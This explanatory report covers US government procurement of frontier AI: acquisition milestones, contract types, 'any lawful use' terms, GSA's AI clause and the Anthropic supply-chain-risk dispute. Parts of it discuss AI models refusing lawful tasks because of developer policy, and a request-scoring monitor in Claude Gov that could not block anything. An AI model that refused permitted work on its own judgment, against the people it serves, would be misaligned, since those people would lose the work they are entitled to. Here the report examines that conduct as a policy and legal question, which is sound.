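# Government procurement of frontier AI: the incentives of contractors, officers, overseers and AI developers

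## How governments buy weapons and frontier AI, and who checks the purchase

Government procurement of frontier AI means public bodies buying the most capable general-purpose AI models on sale at a given time. The few companies that train and sell these models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, are usually called developers or AI vendors. The United States is the largest government buyer and has the longest public record of such purchases. The Department of Defense, often called the Pentagon, makes the most closely watched US deals. In September 2025 an executive order gave the department a second name, the Department of War, which the Congressional Research Service treats as secondary.

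The department buys AI models using rules and offices that were developed for buying aircraft, ships and trucks. Those rules are designed for purchases in which the government orders something nobody has built yet, pays for its development and tests it before buying in quantity.

### One truck, from requirement to fielding

The Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV) is an armoured truck that the US Army and Marine Corps ordered as a successor to the Humvee, in service since 1985. Such a program starts with a requirement, a document in which the armed services state what they need. Officials then compare possible ways to meet it, and the buying service appoints a program manager to run the purchase from day to day.

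After that, a senior official called the milestone decision authority decides whether the program may enter each new phase. Boards and staff advise, but the Department of Defense's *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020), the instruction for large weapon purchases, makes this official the "sole and final decision authority". Milestone A starts the technical groundwork, in which several companies normally compete to show that new technology works. Milestone B formally launches the program and commits money to detailed design, prototypes and testing. Milestone C lets production begin at a low rate. The decision on full-rate production comes later, once testers have tried the product in realistic conditions.

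The Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV) went through an earlier version of this sequence. Three industry teams won awards for the groundwork phase in October 2008, according to Feickert (2014), in *Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV)*. In August 2012 the Army moved to full development and awarded AM General, Lockheed Martin and Oshkosh contracts worth about $185 million in total. It wanted 22 prototypes within a year and set a target cost of $250,000 for the basic vehicle. Tests began in September 2013 at ranges in Maryland, Arizona and Alabama, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV)* (2016).

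In August 2015 the Army gave Oshkosh a low-rate production contract for the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle. Although production was to be low-rate, the contract came to $6.7 billion and, with its eight options, covered 16,901 vehicles. The Congressional Research Service's *Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV)* (2020) says the Defense Department's Inspector General reported in May 2018 that the services had not yet demonstrated the test results they needed to prepare for full production, though the program office had plans to deal with this. The Congressional Research Service's *Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV)* (2019) notes that the Pentagon testing office, in its annual report for 2018, found the truck not operationally suitable, partly because it was unreliable and difficult to maintain.

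The Army then postponed the full-rate decision from December 2018 to early summer 2019 while it considered design changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV)*. Marine units received their first trucks in February 2019 and Army units in April. The Army's acquisition chief approved full-rate production in June, the Congressional Research Service reports. By then troops already had the vehicle, and more than ten years had passed since the first awards. The two critical findings were followed by a delay of about half a year, but they did not stop the program.

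### Managers, testers and auditors

A defence program has two program managers. One works for the defence contractor, a company that mainly builds systems to government order, and generally stays for a long time. The other works for the government and is typically a military officer. The National Research Council's *Industrial Methods for the Effective Development and Testing of Defense Systems* (2012) explains that the officer's posting is often shorter than the gap between two milestones. The officer prepares the strategy and presents it at each milestone, but does not make the milestone decision.

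The contract is signed not by the program manager but by the contracting officer, the official with legal authority to make, change and end an agreement for the government. Contracting officers seldom appear in news about military AI, yet much of what the government can later demand depends on the terms they got into the contract. Will Roberts, a former head of acquisition at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told a Senate committee in 2023 that contracting officers have one of the most important roles in bringing AI into government (*Written Testimony of Will Roberts*).

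*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes three kinds of testing. Contractors and government testers both do developmental testing, to find faults and check the system against its specifications while engineers can still change the design. Only the government does operational testing, which uses realistic conditions to determine whether the system is effective, meaning that it does its job, and suitable, meaning that ordinary units can operate it and keep it running. Live-fire testing measures how well a weapon kills and how well it survives being hit.

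Each military department has its own test organisations. The Pentagon testing office, formally the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, sits above them. It approves the operational test plans of the largest programs and reports to the Secretary and to Congress. Before a large program goes beyond low-rate production, the office must give its opinion on whether the system is effective, suitable and survivable, but the milestone decision authority may approve production whatever the opinion. The timing also weakens the office's influence, because operational testers have traditionally worked with vehicles or aircraft from the low-rate batch. By the time they report, the government has a production contract, a working factory and units waiting for delivery. Staff cuts in 2025 also reduced the office's capacity for oversight, according to the GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*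 (2026).

Other checks come from outside the program's chain of command. The Inspector General investigates within the department. GAO reviews the costliest weapon programs every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covered 104 of them, on which the department plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion. GAO found that major programs now take over 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. GAO can only recommend changes. Of the 13 recommendations in its 2025 report on testing, the department accepted seven in full and five in part, and rejected one.

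Congress can do more because it approves the funding. Its appropriators recently told the Pentagon to brief them on the risks of its purchasing reforms and asked GAO to compare at least three requirements from the old approval process with three from the new one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Sets Guardrails for Pentagon Acquisition Reforms*.

Those reforms are changing parts of the system that produced the JLTV. The department replaced its old requirements process in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. The defence law for fiscal year 2026 puts groups of programs under a single portfolio acquisition executive, in the hope of quicker decisions, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Acquisition Reform Legislative Summary*. But the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*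 still presents the path from Milestone A to Milestone C as the one for equipment that only armed forces use. That path is one of six official pathways, another of which is for software. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense told the department to prefer the software pathway for the software in weapons.

### What the contract settles

Contracts differ in who pays when the work costs more than expected. Under a fixed-price contract, the government pays an agreed sum whatever the seller spends. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, it repays the seller's allowable costs and adds a fee. Suppose a company agrees to develop a radar for $100 million and spends $120 million. With a fixed price, the company loses $20 million. With cost reimbursement, the government repays the $120 million, if it accepts all the costs as allowable, and pays the fee as well. The three JLTV development contracts of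 2012 were firm-fixed-price, so the companies carried the risk of an overrun.

Contracts also differ in the rules that govern them. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main US rulebook for government purchases, with standard clauses and a standard way of settling disputes. According to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026), the government can order changes to a FAR contract, or end it simply because that suits the government. In exchange, the contractor gets certain protections, chiefly the right to bring a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. The contractor typically has to keep working while the claim proceeds, and any remedy is usually money, paid months or years after the event.

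An Other Transaction is a US agreement outside most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), in which the parties negotiate nearly all the terms. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply. If a company wants the right to object to some use of its product, or to withdraw, it has to negotiate that right into the agreement. Likewise, if a buyer forgets to ask for test results, no standard clause requires the company to provide them. Roberts nonetheless wanted every federal agency to be able to sign such agreements, because AI projects vary too much for one type of contract to suit them all.

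### Three routes for a model

The most direct route is an agreement between the department and a developer. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for awards of up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The Pentagon did not promise to spend the full amount. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of tasks, for national security missions that the Pentagon did not specify. According to Tillipman, Anthropic's award was a two-year Other Transaction for a prototype.

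The testing office must report on major defence acquisition programs, and any others on its oversight list, before they enter full production. A program counts as major if the department expects to spend more than $525 million on its research, development and testing, in 2020 dollars, or a larger sum on procurement. A $200 million prototype agreement is well below both thresholds, so it gets the kind of review that found fault with the JLTV only if someone decides to add it to the list.

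A second round of direct agreements followed in May 2026. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies that agreed to supply AI for "lawful operational use" on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Oracle joined a few hours after the first announcement, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which handle secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for networks above that level.

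These agreements may have been less firm than the announcement suggests. The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that, according to a Pentagon official, some of the companies had active contracts, while others had only agreed to terms and expected a formal contract later. The department did not disclose what it would pay. OpenAI was listed for a deal from earlier in the year. Nvidia's agreement covered its Nemotron models, not its chips, according to a person familiar with it.

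The department runs a portal for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, which more than 1.3 million of its personnel used in the first five months. xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini there on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent 2026).

Civilian agencies more often buy through the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency. GSA negotiates prices once and lists them on a schedule, a standing catalogue from which agencies can order without running a full competition themselves. Under an agreement that GSA and Anthropic announced on 27 October 2026, for example, agencies get 40% off the price of Claude, Anthropic's model, and pay by the token, the fragment of text in which developers measure use. They make no minimum commitment and can buy from Anthropic or through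 resellers, as Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) reports. The agreement replaced an introductory offer at a nominal $1. Such a purchase resembles a software subscription, since an agency can start small and stop when it likes, and no program manager has to take the purchase through milestones.

On the third route, the government buys a larger system from an integrator, a company that builds another developer's model into its own product. The best-known case is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir supplies to the US military. Claude ran inside Maven on classified networks, and Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that it was generating proposed targets during the campaign in Iran in early 2026. After Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use, the Pentagon began to remove the company's models. By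 September 2026 the Maven work had moved to other models, which a senior official said had happened "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Whether the government buys a model directly or through an integrator determines which terms each party can enforce. A developer with its own agreement can negotiate directly with the department. When the model is part of an integrator's product, there are at least two contracts, one between the government and the integrator and one between the integrator and the developer, and they may contain different rights and remedies. Tillipman points out that the developer's own deal with the government may then not fully determine how the military uses its model. The government's access to information may also be limited. If it wants the results of a developer's safety tests, it may have a contract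 only with an integrator such as Palantir, which can hand over only what the developer has given it.

### What changes when the product is a model

The Army could put prototypes and a target price into its JLTV plans because nobody had yet built the truck. A frontier model, by contrast, exists before the contract. The developer has trained it for a worldwide market, and the government is one more customer, though a large one. As Roberts put it, the government "does not make it. It buys it." Milestones A and B therefore lose most of their effect, since they work by releasing or withholding money for development, and the developer has already paid for that work. The buyer can still choose among the models on offer, bargain over the terms and run its own tests before using a model.

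A decision on full-rate production assumes a settled design, so the Army can learn something about the next thousand JLTVs by testing one. But AI developers replace their models every few months and adjust them in between, so a test report on a model can be out of date before an official reads it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, told reporters in September 2026 that the industry leader changes "every month", and perhaps every week. Roberts described AI development, purchase and upkeep as going on at once and in cycles, unlike in a traditional program, where budget staff hand over to buyers and buyers to testers.

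Rapid change helps the buyer, which can switch AI suppliers far more easily than an army can change trucks. Michael estimated that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models by September 2026, roughly half a year after the break. He also said that relying on a single model, whoever made it, had been a mistake. But half a year is a long time in a war. Tillipman cites reporting that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it, the administration would have invoked government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

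AI developers also have a greater knowledge advantage over the buyer than weapons makers do. Oshkosh surely knew more about its truck than the Army did, but the Army had prototypes on its own ranges and could drive them until something broke. An AI developer has the training data, the internal test records and often the computers that run the model. The customer can question the model and examine its answers, but this reveals much less about how it will behave in situations nobody thought to test.

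A contract can narrow this gap, but Roberts warned that a government will drive good companies away if it insists on rights to the wrong things, and will end up tied to a single supplier if it concedes too much. He thought two good ways to press sellers on responsible use were to make it a criterion for choosing between bidders and to measure it during testing. Both require definitions clear enough for a contracting officer to apply.

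The Pentagon ran into the same difficulty in October 2026, when it issued contract templates to enforce the administration's rules on political neutrality in language models. The buyer has to learn how a model works to apply those rules, even though they do not concern safety. The information available depends on the contractor's place in the supply chain and its "relationship with the LLM developer itself", according to one template quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), which relied on reporting by DefenseScoop.

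There are three main views on how governments should buy and use weapons and frontier AI. The first is that the government should buy fast and decide for itself, within the law, how to use what it has bought. The second is that some uses need limits that the buyer cannot waive. The third is that a developer or integrator should have to show safety test results before it gets paid. Much of the disagreement depends on four questions of fact: whether a contractor earns more by testing less, whether short postings lead officers to approve milestones too early, whether testing offices and auditors can correct these incentives, and whether AI developers have better reasons to test than defence contractors do.

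## The case for buying fast and letting the government decide on lawful use

The first view is now official US policy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued for it in a speech at the National War College in November 2025, and the administration has since written it into two strategies, a presidential memorandum and contract terms. It holds that the government should accept more risk when it buys, so that troops get equipment sooner, and that only the law should limit what the government does with an AI model it has paid for. Neither claim requires the other, since a government could test a model for years and still insist on the right to use it for any lawful purpose, or buy one within a month and accept the developer's limits.

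### Why delay counts as a risk

"We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Hegseth said, according to Rev's transcript, *Hegseth at National War College*. Acquisition risk is the chance that a purchase goes wrong, for instance because the product is faulty. Operational risk is the chance that troops fail or die because they lack what they need. On this argument, a delay shifts risk from the officials who buy equipment to the soldiers who have to make do with the old kind. The Army took more than ten years to get the JLTV from first awards to first deliveries, and its units kept driving older vehicles in the meantime.

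Hegseth therefore preferred an "85% solution" today to a perfect one that never gets out of testing. He cited the MRAP, a truck built to withstand roadside bombs. Robert Gates, an earlier defense secretary, got it to troops quickly by going around the normal process. Hegseth reasoned that if urgent purchases succeed only outside the process, the process is at fault. He said that the old requirements system often took more than 300 days to approve one document, and by then the threat had changed.

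He also blamed layers of review for diffusing responsibility. Dozens of offices could comment on a requirement, but no single leader could trade speed against performance and cost, and nobody answered for the result. His remedy is to give the new portfolio acquisition executives the authority to decide, with consequences for failure. This is an argument for safety as well as speed, because an official who will be blamed for a fault has a reason to look for it. The strength of that reason depends on what the official's superiors measure and whether the official is still in the job when the fault appears.

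The last argument for speed is that competition and repeated use reveal faults sooner than paperwork does. Hegseth wants at least two qualified suppliers for critical components, and he wants troops to try AI tools early and report back within days. This suits AI models better than trucks, because a developer can send a corrected model to every user at once, whereas the Army had to consider design changes to a truck already in production.

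However, users report only the faults they notice. An analyst will complain about a model that writes poor summaries, but may never learn that an otherwise good summary left out an important report. The 85% figure has a similar weakness when applied to AI. The buyer of a truck with too short a range knows what is missing and can plan around it, while the buyer of a model often needs tests to find out what the missing 15% is.

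### A strategy that rewards speed

The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, released with the speech, covers weapons of every kind. It commits the Pentagon's acquisition office to examining how many milestone and other formal reviews programs go through, and to looking for ones to drop. A companion memo also favours combining milestones where feasible, according to *Discussion on Hegseth memo* (Hastings, 2026), a briefing for the Aerospace Corporation.

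The strategy's "Reduce Test Oversight" section promises fewer "bureaucratic test managers" and more people who test weapons. It returns oversight of testing for most programs from the Pentagon testing office to the military departments. The new portfolio executives are to have direct authority over engineers, testers and contracting staff. Testers would then work for the official whose schedule their findings might delay. The strategy also asks technical experts to help reduce the testing a weapon needs for certification.

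Scorecards are meant to show whether each portfolio is doing well. Hastings lists the time from an approved need to a working capability as the main measure. Secondary measures include the share of commercial content, the number of components with two sources, and how often equipment is available for use. Of these, only availability is much of a guide to whether the equipment works, and it can be measured only after delivery. Senior leaders would step in "by exception", when the data show a problem, so a fault that nobody has tested for would not prompt them to act.

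Planned financial incentives also favour speed. The Pentagon intends to give program managers bonuses for taking risks that turn out well, keep them in post longer, and tie their pay partly to delivery time. Its contracts would reward early delivery and penalise lateness in proportion to the delay.

Hegseth called early and frequent testing essential at some stages but objected to "testing for the sake of testing". Each batch of a new system is to have a fielding date, a goal for its maximum unit cost and a minimum standard of effectiveness, and managers may trade away everything else. The minimum standard is therefore the main safeguard for troops, and it protects them only if somebody sets it high enough and checks that systems meet it. PBS News' *Hegseth delivers remarks at National War College* reported that some experts feared the changes would reduce transparency and leave the military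 with systems that do not work as expected.

### From speed to "any lawful use"

Two months later Hegseth applied the same reasoning to AI. In the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), issued on 9 January, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. His reason was that military AI is a race won by the side that learns faster. He gave no estimate of either risk. The projects he wanted to speed up include AI agents that would help manage battles at every step, from planning a campaign to striking a target.

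Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to get the newest models to users within 30 days of public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, along with data sharing and hiring. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. The law does not require an operational test report for agreements as small as the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI developers, so the board could probably waive most of the testing that the models would otherwise get.

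The memo also gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Hegseth wanted models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. For example, if a developer's policy forbids customers to use its model for designing weapons, a military laboratory that legally used the model for this would breach the developer's ordinary terms, but not a contract that allowed any lawful use. Defense One (2026) describes the effect as holding AI to the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general, rather than to a special, higher one.

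The case for letting the government decide on lawful use rests on democratic authority. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump traced public trust in the military to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from elections through civilian and military leaders to the troops. Suppliers are outside that chain, so if a company can decide which lawful missions its model will support, unelected people can overrule officials whom voters can remove. The Army does not need Oshkosh's approval for the missions on which it uses the company's trucks. Anyone who thinks the law permits too much can ask Congress to change it.

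Supporters also make the practical argument that a commander who builds a plan around a model needs to know it will still work tomorrow. A truck keeps running even if its maker disapproves of the war, but an AI developer may host the model, update it or control access to it long after the sale. They conclude that AI needs stronger contract terms than trucks do. The same facts can support the opposite conclusion, because a company that keeps providing a service is more involved in how it is used than one that has handed over a vehicle. Anthropic's refusal to accept terms permitting all lawful uses turned this disagreement into a public dispute.

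NSPM-11 applies the argument to the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies as well as the Pentagon. They must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system their people depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House.

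Trump also gave the agencies 120 days to change their procurement processes so that they can adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors. Having several vendors partly replaces an "any lawful use" term, because a company that refuses a lawful task can't block it if another company will do it. The term matters most when every good supplier has the same limit, or when switching takes longer than the mission allows, as it could have in early 2026, when commanders relied heavily on Claude.

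The memorandum does forbid agencies to use AI for censorship or for unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, and it makes commanders answer for compliance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, dismissed the memorandum's promises on constitutional rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The criticism gets some support from a provision, common in such documents, that prevents anyone from going to court to enforce the memorandum against the government. Enforcement stays inside the chain of command, which is where supporters of allowing any lawful use would put it.

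### The civilian version: GSA's clause

In March 2026 GSA, the central purchasing agency, proposed similar terms for civilian agencies. The draft clause (552.239-7001), set out in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence for the length of the contract to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose".

A second term said the system must not refuse a request because of the seller's or developer's "discretionary policies". GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Refusals come partly from training and partly from separate filters and account rules. The term would therefore have applied most clearly to the filters and rules, leaving it unclear what a seller had to do about refusals that came from training.

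The draft also allowed only American AI systems and banned any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. Read literally, the ban would exclude a product containing even a small piece of foreign open-source software.

Finally, the clause would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms, even those of a developer with no government contract. The seller would have been responsible for that developer's compliance. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would be responsible for the compliance of the underlying model's developer, although its only agreement with that developer is a standard online form it cannot negotiate. Companies on the GSA schedule would have had 60 days to accept the clause or risk losing their place.

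The draft would still have let an agency and a seller agree to change the licence, including the rule on refusals, for a particular order. Agencies could also have run their own automated tests at any time, including on safety. Sellers would have had to make reasonable efforts to offer 30 days' access to a major new version before withdrawing the old one. They would also have had to report within seven days any change that materially weakened a model's safety guardrails.

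Industry criticised the draft, and so did people who shared the administration's aims. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argued that the draft would undermine its own objectives and the president's wider AI policy. After comments closed on 3 April, the National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026) told contractors that the debate was largely over and that GSA would include the clause in its next schedule update.

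GSA instead rewrote it twice. A version published on 17 June dropped the ban on foreign components, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). More than 75 comments followed. On 28 September GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations that can apply before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October.

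The final clause covers only purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* explains that sellers must "maximize" their use of systems developed and run in the United States but need not use them exclusively. The clause keeps the government's right to run tests and the seven-day notice of weaker guardrails. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that agencies can now suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft tied suspension to performance problems.

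Neither MeriTalk nor FedScoop mentions the lawful-purpose licence or the ban on refusals, the two terms closest to the Pentagon's policy, and GSA did not plan to publish a line-by-line comparison. It is therefore unclear from their coverage whether those terms survived. In the other changes, GSA retreated from demands that sellers said they could not meet but kept its means of checking what it buys.

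### Rules on truth and neutrality

The administration objects to developers' usage policies but has its own requirements for how models should behave. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that give truthful answers to factual questions and are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Hegseth's January memo made benchmarks for "objectivity" a main criterion for choosing models.

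GSA softened these rules in its final clause, where it asks sellers for "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective and no longer bans ideological judgments by name. The Pentagon was firmer three weeks later. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that its contracting policy chief, John Tenaglia, reminded buyers in a memo of 20 October 2026 that compliance with the White House rules is mandatory. He attached three templates. The office that needs the model uses one to select how much transparency to require, another lists the documents for bidders to submit, and the last provides contract wording that Pentagon components may adapt to the risk of each purchase.

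A buyer that believes it should decide how its tools behave can consistently reject a developer's restrictions while imposing rules on the developer. But the templates weaken any claim that requiring documentation necessarily slows purchases too much, since the Pentagon is willing to make evidence about a model's behaviour a formal part of a bid when it cares enough about that behaviour.

### One budget for speed and testing

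NSPM-11 also calls for more rigorous testing. Trump gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to write standard methods for testing AI, and asked for plans for a national security test range. He wanted systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct them.

A program manager under orders to field faster and test more must do both with the same fixed amount of time and money. The law firm Ward & Berry sees this as the main difficulty, and its *Harden It or Ship It?* (2026) points out that the White House offers no formula for dividing those resources. Under the 30-day target for new models, each day that testers spend probing a model for faults is a day that the program office cannot give it to users. If the manager's scorecard counts days to delivery, the delay from testing shows up at once, but nobody records the failures that testing prevents.

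The Pentagon replies that testing can become cheaper and quicker. The Department of War wants to move people from overseeing tests to running them, expand test ranges, and make more use of simulation and automated tests. Under the companion memo, permanent test facilities would check modified systems quickly, and common standards would reduce repeated testing of similar components. For AI, a standard method or a shared range would spread the cost over many programs. Once built, an automated set of tests can run on each new model in far less time than a truck's durability test takes.

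An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before release. Ward & Berry treats this as a conflict with rapid fielding, since the scheme holds models back. Early access could also give testers a head start, but this would help only if their results reached the program office and covered its intended uses, and the order is mainly about cybersecurity.

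This reply addresses cost well but incentives less well. A cheaper test still takes time, and a manager rewarded for delivery still has a reason to run fewer tests or overlook an awkward result. The test range also depends on funding from Congress, and the pressure to deliver will remain even if that funding doesn't come. Ward & Berry expected the standard methods to set the real minimum for testing. It told contractors to expect that, until those methods arrived, some program offices would lean towards speed and others towards assurance, with different acceptance criteria and contract terms in each.

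## The case for limits the buyer cannot waive

A contract for any lawful use lets the government decide, at least at first, what the law allows. Supporters of limits the buyer cannot waive argue that a buyer should not be the only judge of its own conduct, especially when it may use a model to kill people or watch its own citizens. They disagree about who should set and enforce the limits. Anthropic, as the developer, wanted to do so through its contract and its training of the model. Tillipman, who heads government procurement law studies at George Washington University's law school, argued in March 2026 that contracts cannot do this and that Congress and the courts must.

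### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. Its usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

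These two limits were written policy that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not see what the military asked Claude. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored requests for risk, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic had no access to the scores. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger at the time. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

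During talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction. The company gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably enough, given the harm a mistake would cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. A better model could resolve the weapons objection, but fully resolving the surveillance objection would require a change in the law.

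Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged draft wording by email from December 2025 until early March. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. His account is the best evidence for the government's charge that Anthropic wanted a veto over operations. But Judge Lin found no evidence that the company sought any role in military decisions beyond its usage policy, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

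### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The second threat implied that Claude was essential to national security, even though the first implied that it was a danger.

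Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that this order had no basis in statute.

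Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under section 3252 of Title 10, which concerns the military's sensitive information systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that "we are very close here".

### Two courts and two definitions of risk

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in San Francisco over section 3252 and one in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, over FASCSA. On 26 March, Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in the San Francisco case. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the court weighed the risk of financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI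 during a war.

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that a company does neither by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote the four-page assessment himself. He said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Judge Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to buy AI from someone else.

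The D.C. Circuit ruled the opposite way on 25 September, by two votes to one. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a developer manipulates a model by training it to refuse tasks, whatever the developer's reasons. He did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The two rulings are compatible because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently.

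The courts also drew opposite conclusions from the same negotiations. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority inferred the break was over a contract term, because the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of its public advocacy on AI safety. Judge Lin read the early March emails as suggesting that officials would have made a quiet deal after publicly punishing the company.

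Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She thought Congress wrote FASCSA to counter threats such as foreign sabotage, and that the majority's reading would let a defense secretary threaten any contractor that enforced terms he disliked. The law firm analysis in the National Law Review also describes the ruling as broad. On the majority's reading, the government could designate an online software company because it can cut off customers who do not pay, or an app developer because it can send out updates.

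Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

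In the meantime, the Pentagon excludes Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, while civilian agencies can buy the model, as GSA's October price agreement shows. The standard clause forbids contractors to use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract", but lawyers are not certain whether that covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude. Some contractors may remove all Anthropic products to be safe.

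### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic's refusal probably kept Claude out of the two uses, but it did not stop the Pentagon from pursuing them with other models. By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to other suppliers. Vincent reports that Michael said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. Michael had an obvious reason to say so. But even if the replacements were only about as good, the buyer loses little from one developer's limit once competitors will sell without it.

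The limit cost Anthropic more. The company estimated that the measures, if fully enforced, could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The majority in Washington was unmoved by the damage to Anthropic's reputation, noting that the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

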